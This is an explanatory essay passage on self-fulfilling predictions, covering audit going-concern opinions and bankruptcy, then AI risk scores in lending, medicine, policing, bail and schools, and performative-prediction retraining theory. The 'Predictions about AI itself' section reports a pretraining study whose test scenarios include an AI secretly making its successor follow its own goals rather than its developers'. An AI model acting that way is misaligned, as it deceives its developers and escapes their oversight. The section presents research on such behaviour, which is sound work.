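The ratios and differences are Papakostas and colleagues' estimates, and the other two columns help to interpret them. For a firm with a 5 per cent risk when u is zero, the second column shows the risk when u is one standard deviation worse. The last column is the risk difference multiplied by the number of warnings, which assumes that the average effect also holds for the firms that auditors warned. The effect at those firms could be larger if they were closer to bankruptcy.

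The estimated effect shrinks quickly as the spread grows. If the spread is 0.1, warnings may have caused more than half of the 282 bankruptcies that followed them. If it is 1, they caused about 4 per cent. In the least harmful case that Papakostas and colleagues report, the ratio is 1.51 and the difference is 0.003, or about five bankruptcies.

The ratio of 111 is also more than twice the firm-level average of 52.68, even though it allows for a little private information. Averages of ratios can change that much when some firms' risks are close to zero, so the risk differences are a better guide to how many firms were affected.

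### How much the model can settle

The data can't show which row of the table is right. For firms with given observable features, the model has three facts and, for any chosen spread, three unknown scores. A different spread gives different scores, but they reproduce the same three facts. Spreads of 0.1 and 1 can therefore fit the recorded warnings and bankruptcies equally well, and a sample ten times as large wouldn't show which is right.

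A spread of 0.1 is probably too small. It would mean that an auditor who has uncovered a typical piece of bad news knows only that a 5 per cent risk is really 6 per cent. Auditors probably learn more than that, because they see internal records and cash forecasts and can question managers about them. This is a reason to discount the ratio of 111. A spread between 0.5 and 1 seems more realistic, though the data don't rule out a larger one. As the spread increases from 0.5 to 1, the estimated rise in the chance of bankruptcy falls from about four percentage points to less than one.

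An older method, the bivariate probit model, does produce a single answer. It estimates the correlation between the hidden causes of warnings and the hidden causes of bankruptcy at the same time as it estimates the effect of the warning. But in its standard form it assumes that observable features affect the scores in straight lines. If that assumption is wrong, the model can mistake a curve in the data for private information, or the reverse. Papakostas and colleagues compare their approach with this one, and in their setup a spread of σ corresponds to a correlation of

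σ² / (1 + σ²).

Spreads of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 therefore correspond to correlations of about 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Small changes in the spread have large consequences. One of the paper's figures pairs a correlation of 0.42 with a spread of 0.494, but the formula gives a spread of about 0.85. A reader who relied on the figure would expect a risk ratio of about 34, but the correct ratio is well below that.

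Papakostas and colleagues also compare their method with the E-value, a measure of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an association. For a risk ratio R, it is

R + √(R(R − 1)).

The formula gives about 29 for the raw ratio of 14.7. If no warning had any effect, some hidden factor would have to be about 29 times as common among warned firms and also make bankruptcy about 29 times as likely. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. Factors this strong are possible when few firms fail and auditors are good at finding those that will. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, the lost customer was 28 times as common among warned firms and made failure 20 times as likely. The raw ratio is also not adjusted for differences that researchers can observe, such as losses and debt, which explain part of it without any private information.

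Papakostas and colleagues' model also assumes that a warning never makes a firm less likely to go bankrupt, and this assumption determines the sign of the result. It makes the estimates more stable, but it is a problem if some warnings prevent bankruptcies, as they may by prompting early talks with lenders. If the opinion bankrupted three of a hundred warned firms and saved five, the net effect would be two fewer bankruptcies, but the model could not estimate an effect below zero. The fact that all its risk ratios exceed 1 is therefore not evidence that warnings do harm on balance.

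The model also gives u the same weight in all three lines, so it assumes that whatever privately worries the auditor threatens the firm to the same degree. But an auditor may warn a client for fear of being sued, which has no direct bearing on whether the client can pay its debts. If much of what privately worries auditors is like this, private information explains less of the gap than the model implies for a given spread, and warnings may explain more.

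### Why better prediction does not settle the cause

Many recent studies test whether going-concern opinions help to predict bankruptcy. If adding the opinion to public data improves a prediction, the improvement may show how much more the auditor knew. These studies therefore seem to offer a way to measure auditors' private information, and so to choose a spread.

Gutierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, found that in data from 1996 to 2015, the opinions alone predicted default about as well as a model using financial ratios. Adding the opinions also improved the predictions of models that already included ratios, market data or credit ratings. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) also adjusts for analysts' forecasts and finds, in US data from 1992 to 2018, that a going-concern opinion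 is associated with a 20 to 56 per cent higher probability of bankruptcy. This is far smaller than the raw 14.7-fold gap, although the samples and models differ. Much of the raw gap probably reflects trouble that outsiders could already see.

The association that remains after these adjustments still mixes the auditor's knowledge with the effect of the opinion itself. An opinion would improve the prediction if the auditor knew about a lost customer, but also if the auditor knew nothing special and the bank withdrew its loan after reading the report. A strong inducement effect would therefore make auditors look like better forecasters. The reasons auditors give for their doubts raise the same difficulty. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* finds that bankruptcy was more likely when the opinion cited poor profitability, among clients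 of the largest audit firms, or problems with cash or debt, among clients of smaller firms. Those auditors may have identified the real danger, but lenders could also have read the same paragraphs and reacted to them.

Banks ought to be especially vulnerable to going-concern opinions, since depositors can withdraw their money as soon as they lose confidence. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) follows 414 US banks from 2002 to 2023 and reports that 65.2 per cent of going-concern opinions were false alarms, meaning that the bank did not fail within twelve months. Most warnings therefore did not set off a fatal run within that time. Auditors had given no warning to 89.7 per cent of the banks that failed, so their opinions cannot have caused most of the failures. Neither figure measures how much the warning affected the banks that received one and then failed, which may have been in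 the worst condition to begin with.

### The search for a natural experiment

A more direct solution would be to find what economists call an instrument, in this case something that changes how readily auditors issue warnings but does not otherwise affect whether firms fail. Suppose a new rule raises the share of weak firms that receive a warning from 10 to 15 per cent, and bankruptcies among all weak firms rise from 8 to 8.2 per cent. If the rule affects firms only through the warnings, the five extra warnings per hundred firms caused 0.2 extra bankruptcies, so each extra warning raised the chance of bankruptcy by an average of 0.2/5, or 4 percentage points. The calculation does not require knowing what the auditors knew. It could also detect warnings that save firms, because the result would then be negative.

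Papakostas and colleagues did not have a suitable instrument. One candidate is a 1991 Delaware court ruling that gave directors of nearly insolvent firms wider duties towards creditors. *Third-Party Consequences of Changes in Managerial Fiduciary Duties* compares the change in warnings at these firms with the change at firms that the ruling did not cover. After the ruling, auditors issued more going-concern opinions to nearly insolvent Delaware firms, and more of the opinions were false alarms. The firms were also less likely to dismiss their auditors after a warning, which is consistent with managers putting less pressure on auditors for clean opinions.

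The extra false alarms are slight evidence against a very large inducement effect, since at least some of the additional warnings went to firms that survived. But the ruling was addressed to directors and may have changed how they ran their firms. Directors who must consider creditors may take fewer risks, which would prevent some bankruptcies whether or not the auditor gave a warning. In the invented example above, suppose the rule also made directors more careful and so prevented 0.3 bankruptcies per hundred firms. Bankruptcies would then fall from 8 to 7.9 per cent, and the same calculation would give the wrong answer, that each warning lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, when it really raised it by 4.

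A rule aimed at auditors alone would be a better test of whether going-concern opinions cause bankruptcies. Sweden came closer to this in 2009, when its audit regulator began to discipline auditors much more often over going-concern matters. Auditors responded by issuing more warnings, both to firms that later went bankrupt and to firms that did not. But the change came during the financial crisis, which affected bankruptcies in many other ways. Researchers used the change to study how auditors report, so their work doesn't show how the additional warnings affected the firms.

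More recent studies of the consequences of warnings have mostly examined outcomes other than bankruptcy. Enomoto and Asano, for example, measured investment, which a firm can cut for years without going bankrupt.

Even with a perfect instrument, researchers would need a very large sample. In the example, an effect of 4 percentage points per warning changes the overall bankruptcy rate by only 0.2 points, because the rule changes the auditor's decision at one weak firm in twenty. Researchers would need nearly 290,000 firm-years under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a simple comparison. Papakostas and colleagues had 20,773 firm-years in total.

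## AI risk scores that change the outcomes they score

A large bank's credit model can score hundreds of thousands of applicants in a year, far more cases than researchers have for going-concern opinions, so the effect of its scores should be easier to measure. But a flawed model can do more damage than a mistaken auditor, because the same error affects every decision that relies on the model.

### How an AI risk score differs from an audit opinion

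An auditor who is too pessimistic about a client may harm that client, but other firms have other auditors, who make different mistakes. If a bank's model overstates the risk of lending to self-employed people, the same error harms every self-employed applicant.

The damage also depends on whether the people who use the scores respond to them in the same way. Suppose an applicant asks five lenders for a loan, and each refuses with probability 0.5. If the lenders judge independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3 per cent. If all five use the same score and the same cut-off, the chance is 50 per cent. Each lender is as strict as before, but applicants can no longer get a loan elsewhere if one lender misjudges them. A going-concern opinion also reaches all of a firm's lenders, but they can weigh it against what they already know about the firm.

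Some scores lead to action without anyone making a decision. King and Mertens describe a system that predicts a consumer's interest in a product and automatically displays an advertisement for it, which they contrast with human decisions. When a going-concern opinion breaches a loan covenant, however, someone at the bank still decides whether to demand repayment. Automation removes the person who might have noticed that a score looked wrong, but it makes the score's influence easier to trace because the developers know which scores lead to which actions.

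An auditor either warns that a firm may fail or doesn't, so a firm with a 40 per cent risk of failure and one with an 80 per cent risk may receive the same opinion. An AI model can produce a probability, which lets users respond in proportion to the risk. But many institutions then apply a cut-off, which turns the probability back into a yes-or-no warning. If a bank rejects only applicants whose estimated risk of default exceeds 10 per cent, it accepts someone at 9.9 per cent and rejects someone at 10.1 per cent, although their estimated risks are almost the same. Researchers can compare what happens to people just above and just below the cut-off. They cannot do this with audits, because nobody records how close an auditor came to issuing a warning.

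### What access to the model's inputs would solve

The main obstacle in the bankruptcy studies was that auditors had information the researchers couldn't see. A developer can store every input to an AI model, so researchers with full access would know everything that determined the score. No hidden bad news could then explain both a person's high score and their bad outcome.

Even researchers with full access usually can't compare people who have the same inputs but different scores, because a model normally gives those people the same score. They need another source of variation, such as a cut-off, a change between versions of the model, or a trial that randomly decides which staff see the scores.

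Access to the inputs also doesn't help if users act on facts the model lacks. Suppose a hospital model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent risk of death. Nurses notice that 20 of them look much worse than their records suggest. Those 20 have a 60 per cent risk and the other 80 have a 22.5 per cent risk, so the model is right on average. The nurses give the 20 extra care, which lowers their risk to 45 per cent. Nine of the 20 die, compared with 18 of the 80. A researcher who saw only the model's inputs would conclude that extra care had doubled the risk of death, when it had reduced that risk by a quarter.

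Boeken and colleagues state that, in general, the relation between people's response and the outcome does not depend on the forecast if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. The patients' appearance violates the second requirement. In this example, the nurses now have the private information instead of the forecaster.

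The identification problem in auditing therefore also applies to AI risk scores. A high rate of bad outcomes among people with bad scores does not show that the scores did harm. The auditor's fear of bankrupting a client applies less well to a model, which has no audit fees to lose. Whether a model has any incentive to influence outcomes depends on how its developers train it.

### When withholding treatment makes a model look better

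Medicine has the most fully worked-out case. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, doctors stop giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die soon. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a model can harm patients in this way with no drop in its measured ability to rank them by risk.

In their simple setting, doctors treat either everyone or no one before using the model. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic that the doctors had ignored, and they then treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off. The mix of patients stays the same. If the predicted outcome is survival and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of it, the model then ranks patients at least as well as before. If the doctors previously treated everyone, patients who lose a treatment that would have helped them are worse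 off.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six-month survival in the first group is 60 per cent with or without radiotherapy, but in the second group radiotherapy raises it from 20 to 40 per cent. The model learned from records in which everyone was treated, so it predicts survival of 60 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the second.

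| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Ranking score (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, for a model with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of two shares. In this example, they are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing tumours. Both shares start at 0.60. After the change they are 60/80 and 80/120, so the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

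Twenty more patients have died, yet the model scores better on both measures. The Brier loss improves because survival in the second group has become rarer and therefore easier to predict, which more than offsets the model's new error. A calibration check would reveal that error, since the model predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent survive. But staff might conclude that the model had been too optimistic and retrain it to predict 20 per cent, which could entrench the harm.

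A model that predicts accurately on old records can still harm patients once it is deployed. Whether it does depends on whose treatment changes and how that treatment affects them, and the model's accuracy doesn't measure either. If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same model with the same cut-off could only have helped, because some patients would have gained a treatment and none would have lost one.

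A useful model can also look worse after deployment. Suppose 100 high-risk patients would have 40 heart attacks without medication, and 100 low-risk patients would have 10. Doctors medicate the high-risk group, which halves its heart attacks to 20. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, and heart attacks in the high-risk group would rise back to 40.

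Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated treatments of different strengths to find out whether harm requires unusual conditions. Harm occurred together with AUC gains of more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The simulations involved no real patients, so they cannot show how often this happens in hospitals. Real doctors also consider many characteristics at once and sometimes overrule a model. But they do use rules like the one in the example, such as using the Manchester score, a prognostic score for small-cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis.

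A rule that withholds treatment from patients with low predicted survival can remain in use after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent, including those who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO improves enough to help these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

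### Life support after a poor prognosis

The same difficulty arises when doctors withdraw life support, and data from real patients are available. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors and family agree to withdraw treatment. He dies, but he would have died without treatment even if the prognosis was wrong, so nobody could tell from his death that it was a mistake.

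Withdrawing care from patients judged hopeless can make the prognosis look more reliable than it is. Suppose doctors consider 100 patients hopeless, but each would have a 10 per cent chance of recovery with continued care. If the doctors withdraw care from 80, who then die, and two of the other 20 recover, the prognosis appears to have been right for 98 of the 100. If all 100 had received continued care, it would have been right for about 90.

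Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 people who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and treated at one US centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each death and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital if treatment had continued.

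In 64 per cent of the cases, at least one specialist put that chance at 1 per cent or more. This figure depends on the most optimistic specialist in each group, and all of them put the chance that high in only 16 per cent of cases. At least one put it at 10 per cent or more in 14 per cent of cases. Most of these patients would therefore probably have died anyway, but a small share of 1,431 deaths could still be many people.

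These estimates cannot be checked against actual outcomes. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, and had gained their own experience in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support. Without expert judgement, the data give only a wide range for how many patients would have had a good outcome with continued care. About 26 per cent of all the patients did have a good outcome, and the figure would have been 86 per cent if everyone whose outcome was uncertain would have recovered with more treatment. Neither extreme is plausible, but the observed deaths alone cannot narrow the range.

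Patients whose treatment continued provide better evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest. The study excluded anyone whose life support had been withdrawn in the first four weeks. By two weeks, 16 patients had at least two bad signs, such as absent eye reflexes and a severely abnormal brain-wave recording, and none of them had a good outcome a year later.

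This suggests that a careful prognosis can be accurate without causing the outcome it predicts. Goetze and colleagues also cite larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal played little or no part, that found the same result for pairs of bad signs. But a group of only 16 patients could have no recoveries by chance, even if the true recovery rate were about one in five. The combined signs also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly.

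Single signs in the first week were less reliable. Among patients who later had a good outcome, 17 per cent of those tested had lacked eye reflexes and 11 per cent had had a severely abnormal recording. Most decisions to withdraw life support come between about three and ten days after the arrest, when some of these misleading signs are still present. The danger of a self-fulfilling prognosis therefore seems greatest when doctors act early on one bad sign. The German doctors knew the test results, so the results could still have affected later care.

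*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a paper on patients with severe brain injuries and illnesses, warns that an AI model trained on hospital deaths may learn when doctors used to limit treatment as well as which patients were biologically at risk. If doctors limited treatment early for older patients, the model may give older patients a worse prognosis than their condition justifies.

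How large this bias is is hard to tell. According to *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*, withdrawing care because of a score makes the score look more accurate, but doctors sometimes withdraw care from patients with good scores, which makes it look less accurate. The developers of max-ICH, a score for brain haemorrhage, avoided part of the problem by using only patients who had received full treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

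Withdrawing treatment can be the right decision even when a prognosis is uncertain. King and Mertens use such a case to show that a self-fulfilling prediction need not involve confusion or bad intentions. The doctors know that the patient will die without treatment, and they withdraw it to spare the patient something worse. But they then lose the chance to find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

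### Policing, credit, bail and schools

King and Mertens argue that in most other cases, the people involved mistakenly treat something as outside their influence when their own actions affect it. Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will be high, shows how this can happen even if the forecast doesn't affect crime.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and ordinary patrols record 20 of them. A faulty crime-forecasting program flags one district at random as a hotspot. The police double their patrols there and record 40 offences. The records match the forecast, although the districts are equally dangerous. King and Mertens distinguish this effect on measurement from an effect on the thing being measured. If the extra patrols deterred offenders, and researchers counted crime by an independent method, the same forecast could make itself false.

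In King and Mertens's version of the story, a second police captain receives the same random forecasts but uses them only to rotate which officers patrol the supposed hotspots. She doesn't change the number of officers in any area, so the forecasts turn out wrong and she discovers the fault. The captain who sends more officers sees her forecasts come true, so she has no reason to look for a fault.

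This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The analyst can say that she only made a forecast, and the captain can say that she only responded to it. King and Mertens think the problem gets worse when companies separate the people who build predictive models from the managers who use them, since neither group sees the whole process. They compare the problem to implicit bias, where people may not be fully accountable for an effect they don't notice but can still work to become aware of it.

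Credit scores can affect the outcome more directly. King and Mertens cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that marking someone as a poor risk raises the cost of their borrowing and so makes insolvency more likely. A borrower who could repay a loan at 8 per cent interest may default on the same loan at 20 per cent. The policing and credit examples show how scores could fulfil themselves, but not how often they do.

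Bail scores can also prevent the outcomes they predict. If a high score leads a judge to detain a defendant, that person can no longer miss a court date. But judges may not change their decisions much in response to the scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) analyzed more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Releases before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased, and racial disparities in detention did not change.

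An accurate dropout warning can have similarly little effect. Perdomo and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied nearly ten years of data from a system that predicts which pupils may drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no benefit. They also argue that schools could direct help just as efficiently by using information about pupils' schools and districts, without individual scores.

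The results from Kentucky and Wisconsin suggest that a score's influence depends heavily on what people do with it. A judge can ignore a score, and a school may have no effective help to offer a flagged pupil. A score has a much more direct effect when a bank uses it to reject applicants automatically.

### Predictions about AI itself

Predictions about AI can affect AI systems even if nobody decides to act on them, because developers train language models on internet text. This text includes research papers, news and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model that learns from these accounts how AI assistants behave might then behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Misalignment here means that a system acts against its developers' intentions.

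The researchers tested the idea by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus extra documents that made up about 1 per cent of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems that misbehaved, and for the other, systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

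The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

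| Training text | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers controlled the training text, so they avoided the identification problem in the bankruptcy studies. The experiment gives strong evidence that examples of good behaviour can improve a model's answers, even on questions that no extra document matched. Its evidence that warnings about AI make models worse is much weaker. The documents about misbehaving AI raised the share of misaligned answers by six percentage points, to 51 per cent, on matched questions and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would give misaligned answers about as often, 50 per cent of the time.

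Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the drop from 45 to 31 per cent cannot show how much published risk assessments contributed. Many of the documents that helped also discussed misbehaviour. They described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and leaving out all discussion of the risks would have removed those examples too.

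Developers normally train a model further before release to make it safer and more helpful. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers to 34 per cent of the matched questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training text included descriptions of well-behaved AI.

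The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. Timing matters, however, because some versions that were given such documents only late in their initial training remained more misaligned after the additional training.

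These models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. Training was also too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The 36-point improvement from examples of good behaviour is probably not due to chance, but the six-point rise from examples of bad behaviour could be. That six-point rise is the result that matters most to anyone worried that publishing warnings about AI will make them come true.

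## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it influenced

The language models in that experiment learned from text that people had written. A risk model in regular use also learns from outcomes that its earlier versions affected. The bank or hospital that runs it acts on the forecasts, records what happens, trains a new version on those records and repeats the process.

Suppose a developer has records of many firms like the one in the worked example, whose risk of failure is 0.1 + 0.8p after a published forecast of p. The records predate any forecasts, so the first model learns the baseline risk of 0.3. The developer then retrains the model on the failures that follow each published forecast.

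| Version of the model | Published forecast | Risk after publication | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.226 |
| Second | 0.340 | 0.372 | 0.235 |
| Third | 0.372 | 0.398 | 0.240 |
| Fourth | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.244 |
| Eleventh | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.250 |

Each retraining closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the fixed point at 0.5. Nobody intends to influence the lenders. The developer sees only that the last model was slightly too optimistic, and corrects it. By the eleventh version, the forecast is within half a percentage point of the observed failure rate, so the model looks well calibrated. But about 18 more firms in every hundred now fail than would have without forecasts.

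The Brier loss gets worse throughout, because the growing uncertainty of the outcome outweighs the shrinking error in the forecasts.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning and described the loop in general terms. Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaced that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The firm's model has a single parameter, the forecast p, and the map gives a failure rate of 0.1 + 0.8p.

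Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that follow its own deployment:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce.

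For the firm, the stable forecast is 0.5. With Brier loss, the performative risk works out as

PR(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

Performative risk is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1, where it equals 0.1. Retraining therefore leads to the forecast with the highest performative risk.

The developer can't discover this from the records at the stable point. Half of those firms failed, so a constant forecast of 0 would have had a loss of 0.5 on them, twice the existing model's. But if the developer published 0, more lenders would stay, only a tenth of the firms would fail, and the loss would be 0.1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model.

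The firm's case is not isolated. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. Perdomo later proved that a forecast can pass a very wide class of calibration tests and still have the highest possible performative risk. In his example, a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between two forecasts near one half. The loss is about 0.25, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01.

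Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data, ε measures how strongly the model changes the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss function curves. For the firm, this limit is 0.8, which is too loose to be useful because no probability is more than 0.5 away from the stable point.

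### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The strong convexity, γ, is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best model. The steeper the curve, the less the best model moves when the data shift. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and therefore how far the best model moves. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With Brier loss, β and γ are both 2, so the firm's factor equals its sensitivity, 0.8.

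If the condition fails, the result of repeated retraining can depend on the first model. In the hypothetical bank run constructed by Oesterheld and colleagues, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Near 0.6, a change in the forecast changes the risk by a larger amount, so a newspaper that starts at 0.55 and keeps retraining will drift down to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.65 will drift up to 0.9. A small error in the first forecast could therefore make the eventual risk of a run nine times as high.

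When decisions depend on a cut-off score, a model's predictions can keep changing each time it is retrained. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a model for the German public employment service that predicts which jobseekers will be out of work for a long time. Those with high scores are more likely to get a training course, which may help them find work sooner. Suppose one group has a 60 per cent risk without the course and 30 per cent with it, and the service offers the course to anyone scored above 50 per cent. The first model predicts 60 per cent, so the group gets the course and the risk falls to 30 per cent. The retrained model predicts 30 per cent, so the group loses the course and the risk returns to 60 per cent. The next retraining restores the course, and the cycle repeats.

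Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice", partly because cut-offs are so common in medicine and education. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, for models with many parameters, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable once the influence is even slightly too strong.

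Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. However people react to the models, some such mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would do better on the pooled data from all of them. Earlier methods for finding a stable mixture required a very large number of deployments, which is impractical for a platform that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments Farina and Perdomo's method needs grows roughly with the number of parameters and only slowly with the precision required. But a stable mixture can still have a high performative risk.

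Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about cases where predictions strongly influence outcomes. He assumes the average outcome is a fixed part plus a feedback coefficient times the last prediction, as in 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the last prediction. If the coefficient is above 1, plain retraining diverges. A penalty of size δ on large predictions divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, and retraining then converges as long as the coefficient is below 1 + δ. The final predictions have the wrong scale, but they rank cases by the fixed part, which could be a video's quality.

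That is useful for recommending videos but less so for risk, where the level matters. The ranking can also fail if feedback differs between cases, which Hardt's analysis allows for. Suppose one firm has a fixed part of 0.10 and feedback of 0.8, and another has 0.15 and 0.5. Retraining without a penalty raises the first firm's forecast to 0.5 and the second's to 0.3. The first firm ranks as riskier only because its lenders respond more strongly to forecasts.

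Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text, each round removes a tenth of the gap between the model and that text, so about 12 per cent of the gap is left after 20 rounds. This assumes the human text stays the same, which may not hold if people start to write like the model output they read.

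### What a lower performative risk can mean

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide any change in performative risk into learning, which means predicting better under current conditions, and steering, which means changing conditions to make prediction easier. If the firm's developer switches from predicting 0.5 to predicting 0, the loss on existing records rises from 0.25 to 0.5, but steering then lowers the loss by 0.4, to 0.1.

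Switching to a forecast of 1 would reduce the loss by the same amount. One firm in ten fails after a forecast of 0 and nine in ten fail after a forecast of 1, yet both forecasts have a performative risk of 0.1. More predictable outcomes allow a lower Brier loss, whether or not anyone wants those outcomes. A lender could make defaults easier to predict by offering terms that nearly every borrower can meet, or terms that almost none can. A video service could make visitors' choices easier to predict by showing them such a narrow range of clips that their choices hardly vary.

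Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, calculated how far a developer would push a yes-or-no outcome by minimising performative risk. In their one-round model, if the feedback coefficient is one half or more, the best forecast is always 0 or 1. Weaker feedback also distorts the forecast, though less. If the lenders react so mildly that the firm's risk is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, then a forecast of 0.3 is exactly right and has a loss of 0.21. A forecast of 0.233 lowers the risk only to 0.287, so it is wrong, but its loss is slightly lower, at 0.207.

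Ordinary retraining isn't a search for such forecasts, since it takes the latest records as given. When people's reactions reinforce the forecast, Tsoy and colleagues find that a developer who starts from the baseline and ignores feedback leaves the outcome at the baseline. That result depends on their assumption that publishing the baseline risk has no effect. In the worked example, publishing it does affect the firm, so the forecast drifts with retraining. When people act against the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road predicted to be busy, ignoring feedback moves the outcome further than minimising performative risk would.

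### Loops among several models

A model that would converge if retrained alone may not converge when other models are retrained too. Suppose a firm borrows from two banks with separate models, and its risk of failure is 0.6 times the first forecast plus 0.6 times the second, minus 0.1, kept between 0 and 1. If either bank kept its forecast fixed, the other's retraining would converge, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both forecasts start at 0.52 and the banks retrain together, the forecasts rise to 0.524, 0.529 and 0.535, and eventually to 1, or certain failure. If both start at 0.48, they fall towards 0 instead. Each bank could test its own model, find moderate feedback, and not discover that the two models are unstable together.

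*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general test for whether retraining converges. Each entry in its reflexivity matrix is the most that deploying one model can shift another model's best response. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance can grow per round in the long run. If it is below 1, retraining converges to a single equilibrium. For the two banks it is 1.2, so the test does not guarantee convergence.

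The test for convergence depends on which models affect which others, as well as on how strongly. If four models form a ring and each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.8, the spectral radius is 0.8 and retraining converges. An older test, which combines all the influences into one number, gives 1.6, which is too high to guarantee convergence.

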